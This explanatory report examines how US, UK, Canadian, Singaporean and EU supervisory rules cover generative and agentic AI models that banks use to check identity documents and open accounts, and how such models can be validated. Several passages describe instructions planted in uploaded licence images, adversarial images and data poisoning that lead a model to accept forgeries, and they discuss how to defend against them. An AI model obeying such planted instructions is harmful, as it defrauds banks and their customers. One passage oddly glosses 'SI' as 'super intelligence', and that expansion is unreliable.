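A generative model that returns a score would probably have met the 2011 definition, since it uses a statistically based method to turn input data into a number. Footnote 3 excludes it because of the type of model it is, regardless of its output. This exclusion causes difficulty when a bank feeds the score into a traditional scorecard, along with facts such as the age of the applicant's phone account. The guidance covers the scorecard, and the agencies list input quality among the things that affect a model's risk. A careful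 validator would therefore examine how reliable the generative score is, but a less careful one could treat it as outside data, like a credit bureau's record, and examine only how the scorecard uses it.

Footnote 3 excludes the agent by name, but the agent would not fit the new definition of a model anyway, because opening an account is an action rather than an estimate. It might not have fitted the old definition either, so the footnote only partly explains the gap in guidance on agents.

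SR 26-2 does not define "agentic", so it is unclear which simpler systems count. For example, a bank could use a scorecard to accept every applicant who scores below a threshold, with no human approval. That is a covered model followed by a fixed rule, and few people would call it an agent. If a language model chose which records to consult before applying the same rule, the system would look much more like one. Suppliers may call either design "agentic", so a bank needs to classify such a system by what it does.

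### The OCC's guide for examiners

The OCC addressed generative and agentic AI again in November, in its guide for examiners. According to a footnote, SR 26-2's principles apply to other kinds of AI, so the guide is "more applicable to generative and agentic SI", where SI stands for super intelligence. The guide has sixteen components under six headings, which the OCC calls pillars. Human oversight and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars. The questions in the last column below are illustrations for an identity check, not the OCC's wording.

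| Pillar | Components | A question an examiner might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Can the model only read licences, or can it also change customer records? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | What happens if it accepts a forged licence? |
| Control | Human oversight; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | Could text in an uploaded document make the model take an action? |
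| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human oversight; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Who is responsible for its mistakes? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | Can the bank switch it off and still open accounts? |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | Who tested the version now in use? |

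In its guide, the OCC suggests that a bank could classify uses of AI on a different basis from footnote 3, using the potential consequences of failure, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency". The last of these means, roughly, how much of a decision the bank hands over to the system. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. But SR 26-2 excludes fixed rules, however much money they can move.

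This approach fits identity checks well. A model that copies a name from a licence for a clerk to confirm would rank low, and an agent that opens accounts would rank high. Morrison Foerster says other relevant factors could include how easily the bank can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data is and how widely the system can act. A bank can close a fraudulent account soon after opening it but may be unable to recover money that has already passed through the account.

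The guide distinguishes two kinds of human oversight. With a "human in the loop", a person approves an output before the bank uses it. With a "human on the loop", a person monitors the system and can step in. The OCC lets banks consider volume when choosing between them. In the hypothetical bank, spending five minutes reviewing each of the million applications would take about 83,000 hours a year, or about 46 full-time staff. A large bank could afford that for a decision it considered risky enough. Reviewing only the flagged cases takes much less staff time, but then no person approves the automatic acceptances.

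Morrison Foerster report that some of the traditional model risk management principles "may be instructive" for generative and agentic systems, from development through to monitoring. A bank might change how often and how much it tests, and how independent the testers are, for reasons such as the potential consequences, how quickly the model changes, its reliance on a supplier and its non-determinism (it can give different answers to the same input). In practice, an examiner can therefore draw on much of the reasoning in SR 26-2 when asking about a model the guidance excludes.

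The cybersecurity component covers access to the system, the integrity of its data and model, and the response to incidents. Most of these controls are designed to keep intruders out, and they offer less protection against an applicant who uploads an altered image through the proper channel. A bank may also treat an agent's permissions and tools as part of its "attack surface", the places where an attacker could do damage, which is more useful against planted instructions. If the model that reads a licence lacks permission to change customer records, an instruction hidden in the licence cannot make it change them.

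The range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may also depend on how material the use is. The guide's advice on monitoring is more relevant to deliberate attacks, because it suggests looking at rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance. A detector could keep its usual 95% catch rate for months while always accepting one unusual kind of altered image, and the average would not reveal the failure.

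Another suggestion is that a bank's plans for coping with failures may cover outside AI agents that use its channels, such as a customer's assistant logging in to pay a bill. The bank may then have to decide whether it is authenticating the customer, the assistant or both.

Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the guide, because it creates no supervisory expectations. An examiner may ask how a bank tests for planted instructions, but the guide gives no ground for criticizing a bank that doesn't test for them. Many banks will probably prepare answers anyway, since they now know what examiners may ask. The guide is written for OCC examiners, so it does not direct examiners at the Federal Reserve or the FDIC.

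### What supervisors can still enforce

SR 26-2 is not binding even on the models it covers, so excluding generative AI removes less supervisory power than it may seem to. Supervisors can still act against unsafe or unsound practices and violations of law, whatever kind of system is involved. The exclusion matters more because it changes what they have to show.

Before 2026, no regulation defined an unsafe or unsound practice. The agencies explain in the Federal Register that some courts relied on a 1966 description by John Horne, then chairman of the Federal Home Loan Bank Board. It covered imprudent conduct whose "possible consequences" would be abnormal risk, loss or damage. The rule that the OCC and FDIC issued in August 2026 defines the term more narrowly, and the OCC specifies that a mere possibility of material harm is not enough.

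A tester might show that a bank's multimodal model accepts a forged licence if the image contains a hidden instruction, before any criminal has tried this at the bank. Under Horne's description, an examiner could point to the possible losses, but the new definition would require the examiner to show that the bank is likely to suffer material harm if it carries on. The lower standard for a matter requiring attention includes "reasonably foreseeable conditions", so evidence that criminals had used the same method against another bank would help to meet it.

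Another obstacle is that the loss may be too small to count as material harm. The OCC's summary of the rule gives no figure for material harm. If an examiner set the threshold at 5% of annual profit, it would be $15 million for a bank that earned $300 million a year, or 1% on $30 billion in assets. At $4,000 for each fraudulent account, the bank would have to miss 3,750 frauds to lose that much, 15 times as many as in the original example. If all 5,000 fraudulent applicants used a method that always worked, the bank would lose $20 million, which would exceed the threshold. If the detector went from missing 250 frauds to missing 2,500, the loss would be $10 million, which would not.

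The rule could help an examiner in two ways. The agencies may consider several poor practices together, so weak testing might count for more at a bank that also gives its model broad access to customer accounts. They must also consider each bank's size, complexity and activities, and the threshold for material harm falls as the risk from those factors rises.

Other recent changes also make supervisory criticism harder. In June 2025 the Federal Reserve announced that reputational risk would no longer be part of its examination programmes. The OCC and FDIC rule also excludes reputational damage that does not affect a bank's finances. If a bank's face matcher became notorious for rejecting older customers, examiners would find it hard to criticise the bank for the reputational damage alone. Also in 2025, the OCC told community banks that its model risk guidance did not require annual validation.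 It has since rewritten its enforcement manual and published its manual on matters requiring attention for the first time, according to Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026).

The OCC and FDIC received 36 comments on the proposed rule. One supporter complained that a high percentage of examiners' findings concerned non-financial risks. Opponents argued that the agencies were neglecting operational risks and risks to consumers, and that banks might improve their financial results by reducing controls. One opponent cited the 2008 financial crisis as evidence that regulations cannot keep up with rapid changes in banks' products.

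The agencies replied that they expect banks to operate prudently and would deal with any material financial risk that resulted. They also gave a reason to concentrate on material financial risks: Silicon Valley Bank and other large banks failed in March 2023 because of what the agencies described as underlying financial weaknesses. That is a fair argument about how to assign a limited number of examiners, but it does not answer the point about operational risk.

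The agencies do not need to show financial harm when a bank violates the law. They can require the bank to correct the violation without issuing a matter requiring attention, but in that case they can demand nothing beyond what the law requires. Identity proofing is therefore easier to enforce than payment screening, because banks have a specific legal duty to identify their customers. An examiner would still have to show that the bank had failed in that duty, and accepting one forged licence would rarely be enough to show this.

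### Why the agencies left generative AI out

The agencies say they excluded the technology because it is new and changing quickly. The OCC (2026) presented the revised guidance as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and base examinations on risk. Orrick reports that industry feedback and OCC comments had suggested that the old guidance was being applied more rigidly than the agencies intended, particularly at community banks.

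This argument has some merit. If the agencies had written detailed tests for multimodal models in April 2026, banks might still be running those tests after suppliers had replaced the models. SR 11-7's annual review would also have been poorly suited to a model whose supplier can change it several times a year. And a bank that had passed the official tests might be slower to look for attacks they didn't cover.

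But these are reasons to avoid detailed requirements, and SR 26-2 contains very few. Comparing a model's decisions with actual outcomes, or having an independent reviewer look for its weaknesses, makes sense for any model that decides who gets an account. The OCC appears to accept this, since its guide gives examiners some of the same principles for reviewing generative systems. The agencies could have applied those principles to all models in April and left the methods to each bank.

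A critique in American Banker focuses on accountability. It argues that SR 11-7 assigned named people to each model, including an owner, and that AI agents worsen all of its concerns about the new guidance. It asks whether banks could name the person responsible if an agent's decisions disadvantaged one group of customers. A bank could still appoint an owner for every AI system, as the OCC's guide suggests, but neither the guide nor the new guidance requires it.

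The OCC and the Federal Reserve now ask about AI in every routine examination, including its use in customer verification, according to Tolomia (2026), who cites reporting by Reuters. As of mid-2026, the agencies were mostly gathering facts and had not required any specific practices.

In April the OCC said the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request is a way to collect evidence from banks and others, and it imposes no duties. The agencies would have to write new guidance, or change footnote 3, before the principles in SR 26-2 applied to a generative model that compares faces.

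## How British, Canadian, Singaporean and European rules treat the same models

Unlike the United States, Britain, Canada and Singapore have supervisors whose definitions are wide enough to include generative models. The European Union has a separate law that regulates AI according to its use. For example, a bank might buy a general multimodal model that reads a photograph of an applicant's driving licence and answers "open" or "refuse" with a sentence of explanation. The bank's software then opens the account or turns the applicant away. In the United States, SR 26-2 excludes this model because it is generative.

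### United Kingdom

The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks' safety and soundness, set out Britain's principles for managing model risk in *SS1/23* (2023), which took effect on May 17, 2024. The principles apply to any model that informs business decisions, "regardless of technology" and of whether the bank built or bought it.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) defines a model as a quantitative method, in much the same terms as SR 11-7. The main difference is that the output can be "quantitative or qualitative". A model that outputs "open" or "refuse" therefore qualifies, even if it never produces a score.

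Several banks and other respondents asked the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) to explain the difference from SR 11-7. In *PS6/23* (2023), which accompanied the final principles, the PRA replied that it wanted to include AI with qualitative output, such as software that recommends products to customers. A model that takes in pictures and returns words converts the pictures to numbers and uses statistical patterns from its training to calculate which words should come next, so a bank would have a weak case for arguing that it is not a "quantitative method".

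The PRA also asks banks to consider applying the principles to complex fixed rules that have a material effect on business decisions, and mentions financial crime systems as a possible example. The principles could then cover the software around the model, including any rule for handling an answer the software can't interpret. In the Coinbase study, the software allowed the payment when it received such an answer.

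A bank would struggle to rate this model as low risk. The PRA associates higher risk with complexity, unstructured data and outputs that are hard to predict or reproduce, all typical of a general model reading photographs. The PRA expects more rigorous and frequent validation for riskier models. It also counts legal breaches and damage to a bank's reputation as consequences of model risk, so the 9,950 applicants the hypothetical detector wrongly flagged could matter even if losing them cost the bank little.

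The PRA's model risk principles apply only to UK-incorporated banks, building societies and certain investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. A bank that uses the standard capital formulas is outside their scope, even if it opens every account through a phone app. The PRA first proposed to include all firms, then narrowed the scope because it had not finished defining the smaller banks that would get simpler rules. It noted that every firm must still manage the risks of its models. Even so, a bank's method of calculating capital is a poor guide to how much it relies on remote identity checks.

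The Prudential Regulation Authority applies the principles in SS1/23 to the overseas subsidiaries and branches of British banking groups, but not to foreign banks' branches in Britain. A British bank's American subsidiary would therefore have to validate the account-opening model under SS1/23, even though SR 26-2 excludes it. An American bank's London branch could use the same model, and neither document would apply.

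The PRA expects banks within scope to have independent validators judge whether a model suits its particular use. Whoever approves the model should make sure the bank acts on the validators' recommendations. Validation normally comes before use, but a bank can grant temporary exceptions. The PRA accepts that suppliers need not disclose proprietary information, but expects the bank to have enough documentation to validate its own use of the product.

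The principles fit hostile inputs less well. The Prudential Regulation Authority traces model problems to an unsuitable method, poor or irrelevant data, faulty implementation and use outside the model's proper scope. A photograph of a licence with an instruction planted in it would presumably count as poor data, but it might be sharp, complete and similar to thousands of others, so a validator who checked data quality in the usual way could easily pass it.

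In its 2022 consultation, the PRA asked whether the principles were sufficient for AI. Of the 26 respondents, 11 answered the question, and they broadly agreed that the principles were sufficient. The main difficulties they raised were coordination between departments, explaining outputs, models that change frequently, monitoring, and fairness. Deliberate attempts to deceive a model were not among them. That omission is understandable for 2022, but the respondents' agreement is weak evidence that the principles suit today's multimodal models.

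SS1/23 sets out expectations, so a shortfall does not automatically lead to a penalty. The bank has to assess itself against the principles at least once a year, prepare a plan to fix any weaknesses and report to its board. The PRA does not routinely collect these documents but can ask for them. The bank must also make a senior manager, usually the chief risk officer, accountable for the whole framework. The critic in American Banker wanted this kind of named responsibility for AI agents in the United States.

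### Canada

In Canada, the new version of *Guideline E-23*, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), explicitly includes AI and machine learning, but it does not take effect until May 1, 2027. The version it replaces covers methods that "generate quantitative estimates", according to a client advisory from DWW. Until then, a bank would probably have to follow the guideline if it used a model to produce a score from 0 to 100, but could argue that the guideline does not apply if it used the same model to produce a verdict in words.

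The new definition removes this distinction. DWW reports that it includes any model that "processes input data to generate results", and a decision to open an account is a result. The guideline also covers more types of institution than SS1/23, including insurers, trust and loan companies, and foreign banks' branches in Canada. It applies regardless of how a bank calculates its capital.

OSFI proposed a twelve-month transition. Institutions asked for three years, and OSFI settled on the May 2027 date, noting that many had already started work. It also clarified that the guideline applies in proportion to risk, taking account of an institution's size, strategy, complexity and links with other institutions.

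Under such a broad definition, a large bank may have thousands of tools that process data to generate results. It can't examine all of them closely, so proportionality matters a great deal. Under E-23, an independent review comes before deployment, but its depth depends on the risk rating the bank gives the model. The same model may receive a light review if the bank describes it as a document reader, but should receive a thorough one if the bank describes it as the system that decides who gets an account.

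An attack on the model would fall under the bank's general duty to control model risk. OSFI's guidelines, like the PRA's statements, are expectations rather than legislation. A bank that ignored Guideline E-23 would risk a worse supervisory assessment and closer attention from OSFI, not an automatic fine.

### Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, wrote separate guidelines for AI instead of widening a guideline on models. It consulted on a draft from November 13, 2025 to January 31, 2026 and issued the final version on October 7, 2026. The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. They therefore cover account-opening models at small banks as well as large ones.

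Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, a law firm's summary of the draft, describes how MAS distinguished models, systems and use cases. A model turns data and assumptions into outputs such as estimates, decisions or recommendations. A system can combine models with other components, and a use case is the real situation where a bank applies them. MAS excluded tools that only follow fixed rules, but a rule attached to an AI model could count as part of a system. A reviewer could therefore examine both the model's output and what the bank's software does with it.

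The draft also had the most specific requirements for review before deployment. A bank would arrange an independent review and a separate technology and cybersecurity review, with the extent depending on the risk. The combination suits the account-opening model because a validator measuring its error rates on ordinary licences might not think of planted instructions, and a security specialist looking for them might not check how many honest applicants the model refuses.

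The risks listed in the MAS draft included prompt injection, which covers planted instructions, and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the material a model learns from, according to Techgoondu, a Singapore technology site. Listing these risks still leaves the bank to decide how many attacks to try, how skilled the testers should be and what failure rate is acceptable.

Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reports that institutions should meet the expectations in Sections 3 and 4, on board oversight and risk management systems, from October 7, 2027. They should meet those in Sections 5 and 6, on controls over an AI system's life cycle, by October 7, 2028. In the draft, the life cycle controls included testing and review before deployment. A bank could therefore have a complete list of its AI systems a year before it has to meet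 the expectations on testing them.

Financial institutions are accountable for AI in the services they deliver, even if another company developed or operates it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). In its response to the draft guidelines, ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for financial firms in Asia, had asked MAS to concentrate on AI that institutions buy directly, because so many suppliers use AI in their own work. This narrower focus would have benefited a bank that bought an identity-checking service, learned little about the models behind it and treated it as an ordinary supplier contract.

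ASIFMA also objected to using complexity as a main measure of risk. It argued that risk comes from how a bank uses AI, how much the bank relies on it and what happens if the AI fails. The OCC takes a similar view in its guide for examiners. The argument is reasonable, but complexity also matters when somebody is trying to deceive the model, because a scorecard with twelve fixed inputs gives an attacker far fewer things to change than a photograph does. MAS's draft used impact, complexity and reliance together, which suits models facing such attacks better than any one of the three alone.

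ASIFMA also objected that the draft acknowledged AI agents but still appeared to rest on the assumptions of traditional machine learning. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance institutions need for agents. Meanwhile, it has worked with industry on more practical material. In March 2026 it published a toolkit with a handbook and case studies, and the Association of Banks in Singapore issued a separate handbook on guardrails for generative AI, according to Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*.

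In July, the Monetary Authority of Singapore and a group of financial firms published a framework for controlling AI agents as they work. Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes checkpoints that verify and record each proposed action before the agent carries it out, and that keep actions within limits the bank has set in advance. Firms have tested the framework in areas including payments and compliance reviews.

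Like limits on a model's permissions, these checkpoints could stop an instruction hidden in a licence from changing another customer's record. But if the instruction was to accept a forged licence, the model would propose opening an account for the applicant, which the bank allows it to do. The checkpoint would need independent evidence about the licence to detect the forgery.

MAS guidelines do not have the force of law, and breaching them brings no criminal or civil penalty, but how well an institution follows them can affect MAS's overall assessment of that institution's risk. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) notes that firms can adapt their approach to their own risk profile, which makes it harder to say exactly when a bank has fallen short.

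### European Union

The EU's AI Act is binding law and places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Union's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024) lists the high-risk uses, and opening an ordinary bank account is not among them. Two entries come close to what the model does, but each has an exclusion that benefits banks.

The biometrics entry covers remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement by comparing features such as their faces with a database. It excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. Comparing a selfie with a licence photo, or a caller's voice with the account holder's recorded voice, is normally that kind of check.

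A model that also reads the licence and decides whether to open the account has more than one purpose, so the bank could not rely on this exclusion for the whole system. The system would still be high-risk only if it fit one of the listed uses. It is harder to classify a search of all customers' faces to see whether the applicant already has an account under another name. The European Commission gives searches of media archives for selected people as an example of high-risk identification, and the bank's search also compares one face with many. But applicants know they are submitting a picture, so the search probably does not count as "remote" identification.

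The other relevant entry covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud. The account-opening model would become high-risk if the bank also used it to decide whether an applicant could have an overdraft. A separate system that only looked for stolen identities or suspicious payments would stay outside this entry. *High-risk AI in banking*, a 2026 blog post from banking.vision, groups fraud detection with credit scoring and money-laundering checks and describes many such applications as high-risk under the Act. The exclusion suggests that systems used only to detect financial fraud are not.

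Insurers get less generous treatment. The Irish law firm William Fry, explaining the Commission's draft guidelines, notes that the entry for life and health insurance has no exclusion for fraud detection. A system that assesses risk and sets prices for that insurance remains high-risk even if it can also detect fraud. The fraud function avoids that classification only if it is a separate system with a different purpose. The same detection method can therefore be high-risk when a health insurer uses it but not when a bank does.

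The exclusions matter because they leave most bank identity checks and fraud detectors outside Article 15 of the Act, the most relevant requirement. Article 15 is more explicit about hostile inputs than the British principles are. It requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses, and it lists inputs "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which describes adversarial images and could also describe planted instructions. Breaching the duties for high-risk systems can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

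Leaving out fraud detectors and identity checks has some justification. A bank that had to complete full legal documentation before updating a fraud detector might respond too slowly to a new scam, and confirming that a willing applicant matches a licence is much less intrusive than identifying strangers in a crowd. But these arguments about delay and privacy do not show that an identity check is less likely to be fooled, or that being fooled does little harm.

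The duties for high-risk systems have not started. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to the uses in Annex III. A bank that used a general model for credit decisions would need to prepare for that date. It might also take on the legal duties of the system's provider if the supplier had not intended the model for that use.

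European banking law still applies to systems that the AI Act does not classify as high-risk. The European Banking Authority, which develops common standards for EU supervisors, compared the Act with banking and payments law in 2025 and found no significant contradictions. That year, the European Central Bank, which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models, but the guide covers models for calculating capital. A supervisor assessing an identity check would rely mainly on general rules about governance, customer identification, suppliers and digital resilience.

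### What a wider definition changes

If the United States deleted footnote 3 and adopted the British definition, the account-opening model would need an owner, a risk rating and an independent validator. An examiner could ask for the validation report and criticise a poor one. These requirements would help with the careless bank that accepts its supplier's accuracy figures, because someone would have to measure the model's errors on the bank's own applicants.

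Testing on a random sample of past applications might not reveal that the model obeys planted instructions. Suppose 10 of the hypothetical bank's million applications contain such an instruction. A random sample of 20,000 would have about an 82% chance of including none of them. Even if one appeared and fooled the model, it would add only one miss among about 100 frauds in the sample. The validator could report an accurate error rate, satisfy an independent reviewer and approve a model that accepts every licence containing the right words.

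The validator would have to create hostile documents to find the weakness. The British principles allow this, and a good validator might decide that checking a model's suitability for identity proofing requires it. A less imaginative validator could follow the same principles and never try. The definition therefore determines whether a validator examines the model, but not whether the test cases expose this failure.

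A supervisor could require banks to test against altered images and planted instructions, and to report the attack success rate, without specifying the images or wording. The EU's Article 15 is already written at roughly that level of detail, though it does not require a success rate. Supervisors have a reasonable objection to prescribing the exact cases. ASIFMA warned MAS that prescriptive rules could quickly become obsolete, and the American agencies argued much the same when they left out generative AI. Suppliers could also train their models to pass a fixed set of attacks.

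The table applies each regime to the account-opening model. For Singapore, the entries on review and hostile inputs describe the draft.

| Regime | Is the model covered? | Review before use | Hostile inputs | If the bank falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom: SS1/23, since May 2024 | Yes, but only at firms that use their own models to calculate capital | Independent validation, with temporary exceptions | Would come under data quality and suitability for use | A plan to fix the weakness, reports to the board and an accountable senior manager |
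| Canada: E-23, from May 2027 | Yes; until then, doubtful if the output is only words | Independent review, in proportion to risk | Would come under the general duty to control model risk | A worse supervisory assessment and closer attention |
| Singapore: MAS guidelines, from October 2027 and October 2028 | Yes, at every financial institution | Independent review and a cybersecurity review, in proportion to risk | Prompt injection and data poisoning named as risks | A possible effect on MAS's risk assessment, but no direct penalty |
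| European Union: AI Act, high-risk duties from December 2027 | Not as high-risk, unless the bank also uses it for a listed purpose such as credit scoring | None under the high-risk rules | Named in Article 15, but only for high-risk systems | No fine under the high-risk rules; general banking law applies |

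## How validation tests work on a general multimodal model

Most banks did not validate Microsoft Copilot before giving it to their staff. They classified it and other generative applications as productivity tools, so the model risk guidance then in force did not apply to them, according to *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, a Risk.net article. The head of AI at a large global bank told Risk.net that "you cannot validate a foundation model." Bank of America and Goldman Sachs disagreed, and were validating such models by default before the US agencies withdrew SR 11-7.

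The head of AI has a point about Copilot, which can draft an email, summarise a contract or answer a question about a spreadsheet. Much of that work has no single right answer to test against. Checking a driving licence is a narrower task with a right answer, because the licence is either genuine or forged. The bank can count how often the model gets it wrong, although it may not find out until months later. A bank can therefore validate one use of a foundation model without validating everything else the model can do.

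Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi, argues in *A global governance framework for generative artificial intelligence in financial risk management* that banks should classify both the generative system and each application built on it as models, and validate them before use. Sharma conceded to Risk.net that foundation models are hard to validate "in the traditional sense", but argued that the process reveals their weaknesses. *Managing the Model Risks of Generative AI Productivity Tools in Banking* (2025) adds that a productivity tool can influence business decisions even if its output never reaches the financial statements. For example, if a fraud investigator relies on Copilot's summary of a case, an omission could decide whether the bank releases a payment.

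### The model is only part of the system

Suppose the bank uses a general multimodal model, hosted by its supplier, to judge licences. The bank's software sends the model a photograph, a written instruction (the prompt) and some reference pictures of genuine licences retrieved from a library. The model can also use a tool to look up the applicant's address. The model returns "genuine" or "forged" with a reason, and the software accepts or flags the application.

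Any of these parts can change the verdict while the foundation model stays the same.

| Part | A possible change | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Image preparation | The app compresses photographs more heavily | Fine print that would expose a forgery disappears |
| Prompt | The bank asks for "clear signs of forgery" instead of "anything unusual" | The model flags fewer genuine licences but misses more forgeries |
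| Settings | The supplier changes the default amount of randomness | The same picture gets different verdicts more often |
| Retrieval | A state redesigns its licence, and the bank's library still shows the old one | The model flags genuine new licences |
| Tools | The address lookup fails and returns nothing | The model judges with less evidence |
| Surrounding software | The model gives an answer in an unexpected form | The software accepts the application by default |

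These effects can be larger than the difference between two models. In the Coinbase study, Sonnet 4.6 caught much less fraud than the specialised model at first, but caught more than it with recent payments and added rules. A validation report on "Sonnet 4.6" would be little use to a bank unless it specified which of these arrangements the validator tested.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, reached a similar conclusion in a report on generative AI in finance. iason's *GenAI Model Risk Management and Governance in Financial Services* (2026), a consultancy's summary of that report, recommends that banks list whole workflows in their model inventories and put prompts under version control. Informa Connect's *How to validate AI outputs without a right answer?* (2026) also suggests replacing the foundation model with another to test whether the controls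 still work. If they don't, the bank depends on one supplier more than it may have realised.

If every edit to a prompt counts as a change of model, a bank could spend all its time revalidating. It can instead run a short standard test after small changes and save the full review for large ones. In the Bank of England's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), the PRA recommends tracking small changes, because together they can alter how a model behaves. Ten edits that each raise the miss rate by 0.3 percentage points would raise it by three points, even if no single edit was large enough to trigger a review.

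A bank also needs accurate records to decide which systems need the full review. The PRA found that some firms recorded AI models as low complexity in their inventories, although their own policies classed such models as at least medium. The consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025) heard about similar gaps in inventories, monitoring and validation from participants at 10 banks and building societies.

### Conceptual soundness without the design

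A validator can rule out some failures of a fraud scorecard by reading its design, because only a fixed list of inputs can change the score. The design of a general multimodal model doesn't limit what can affect its output in this way, and the supplier usually keeps the training data and much of the design secret.

The validator can still examine the bank's own choices, such as using this model and prompting it for a verdict instead of a score, along with the reasons and tests behind them. Developers make many such choices because they seem to work, without a theory to explain why. iason's *Model Risk Management of GenAI Workflows* (2026), which summarises a paper from the Turing Institute and others, therefore calls for developers to justify them explicitly.

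It helps the validator to know how many alternatives the developers tried. Suppose they tested eight prompts on the same 500 forgeries and kept the one that missed the fewest. If all eight had a true miss rate of 5%, the best could easily show a rate below 4% by luck. The validator should test the chosen prompt on forgeries that weren't used to choose it.

Supplier documents can fill some of the gaps. iason reports that the second paper encourages banks to include in their contracts a right to documents like model cards, which describe a model's intended use, limits and test results. A model card may show that the model reads documents well, but it is unlikely to show whether the training data included a particular state's current licence or any forgeries of it.

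When a model's theory is hard to evaluate, the US agencies' *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2) suggests two substitutes, interpretability measures, which estimate what the model relied on, and benchmarking against other models. SR 26-2 does not cover generative models, but a bank could use both methods on them.

A validator could test which parts of a licence the model relies on by covering one part of the picture at a time and checking whether the verdict changes. If the model still classifies a licence as forged when its altered birth date is hidden, something other than the date must be producing that verdict. If the verdict changes, the result is hard to interpret, because a grey box over the date makes the picture unlike any real licence, and the box itself may have caused the change.

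Common methods for scoring the importance of each input have a related weakness. The Bank of England warns that they assume inputs are independent, which is rarely true. In its staff's research, the most important inputs changed rank, and less relevant ones sometimes rose above them. The problem is probably at least as bad for images, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. The model's own written explanations are no more reliable, and the study of public fraud datasets found contradictory ones.

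Benchmarking is more promising. The bank could run a dedicated document checker on the same 10,000 applications and ask a specialist to examine every case where the two systems disagree. Reviewing 300 disagreements would be manageable. But the comparison can't detect forgeries that both systems accept. If each system missed 250 of the year's 5,000 forgeries, or 5%, about 13 would get past both if their mistakes were unrelated, but all 250 would if they missed the same ones.

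Both substitutes can show that the model usually behaves sensibly, but unlike reading a scorecard's design, they cannot rule out a kind of failure that nobody thought to test. Validators therefore have to rely mostly on outcomes analysis. The PRA also advises firms to consider simpler, more established techniques where AI improves performance only slightly. A bank would have less to prove if it used the general model only to read licences and left the verdict to a dedicated checker.

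### What 3,000 forgeries can prove

Suppose the validator tests the model on 3,000 known forgeries and the model flags every one. The true miss rate could still be above zero. If it were *p*, the chance of catching all 3,000 would be (1 − *p*)^3,000. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the hypothetical bank receives 5,000 fraudulent applications a year, all with forged documents, the model would miss about 5 a year on average at that upper bound.

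The same method works when the model misses some forgeries or the validator has a different number of them.

| Forgeries tested | Missed in the test | Upper bound on the miss rate | Misses a year among 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 50 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.10% | 5 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.16% | 8 |
| 3,000 | 10 | 0.57% | 28 |
| 15,000 | 0 | 0.02% | 1 |

A bound of 5 misses a year would be excellent compared with the 250 that the bank's original detector lets through. But the bound depends on future forgeries resembling those in the test, as if both were random samples from the same pool.

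Forgers often reuse templates, so the 3,000 forgeries might come from only 30 templates. If the model catches either all the forgeries made from a template or none of them, the validator has effectively run only 30 tests. The upper bound on the miss rate then rises to nearly 10%, or about 475 misses a year. A validator should report the number of distinct sources as well as the number of pictures.

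New forgery methods are a bigger problem. If 2% of next year's forgeries used a technique absent from the test and the model accepted them all, the bank would miss 100 from that group alone. The bound gives no protection against an attacker who keeps altering an image until the model accepts it. The Bank of England says more generally that firms often test models on clean, carefully selected data and then use them in noisy or adversarial conditions, which makes the test results too optimistic.

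The 3,000 forgeries also don't measure how often the model flags honest applicants. A model that answered "forged" every time would catch every forgery. The validator would need around 9,500 genuine licences to measure a false flag rate of about 1% to within 0.2 percentage points. For this bank, 0.2 points is about 2,000 honest people a year. Enough licences from smaller groups, such as holders of a rare foreign document, may be harder to find than the forgeries.

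### Late labels and refused applicants

Tests on known forgeries cannot replace results from real applications, but those results arrive slowly. If the bank has so far found only 150 of the 250 frauds it missed last year, it would calculate a miss rate of about 3%, when the true rate is 5%.

Delay also makes a new version of the model hard to judge. At 250 missed frauds a year, the bank misses about 21 a month. Suppose a new version doubled that to 42, and a quarter of missed frauds came to light within three months. After three months, the bank would have found about 10 missed frauds from the first month's applications instead of 5. Even if the miss rate had not changed, chance would produce 10 or more in about one month in 25, so an analyst might reasonably wait for more evidence. The supplier might have replaced the version again before that evidence arrived.

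A bank can reduce this problem by comparing groups of applications at the same age. For example, it could compare January's and April's applicants by the frauds found within three months of each application. This works only if fraudsters in both groups wait about equally long before using their accounts.

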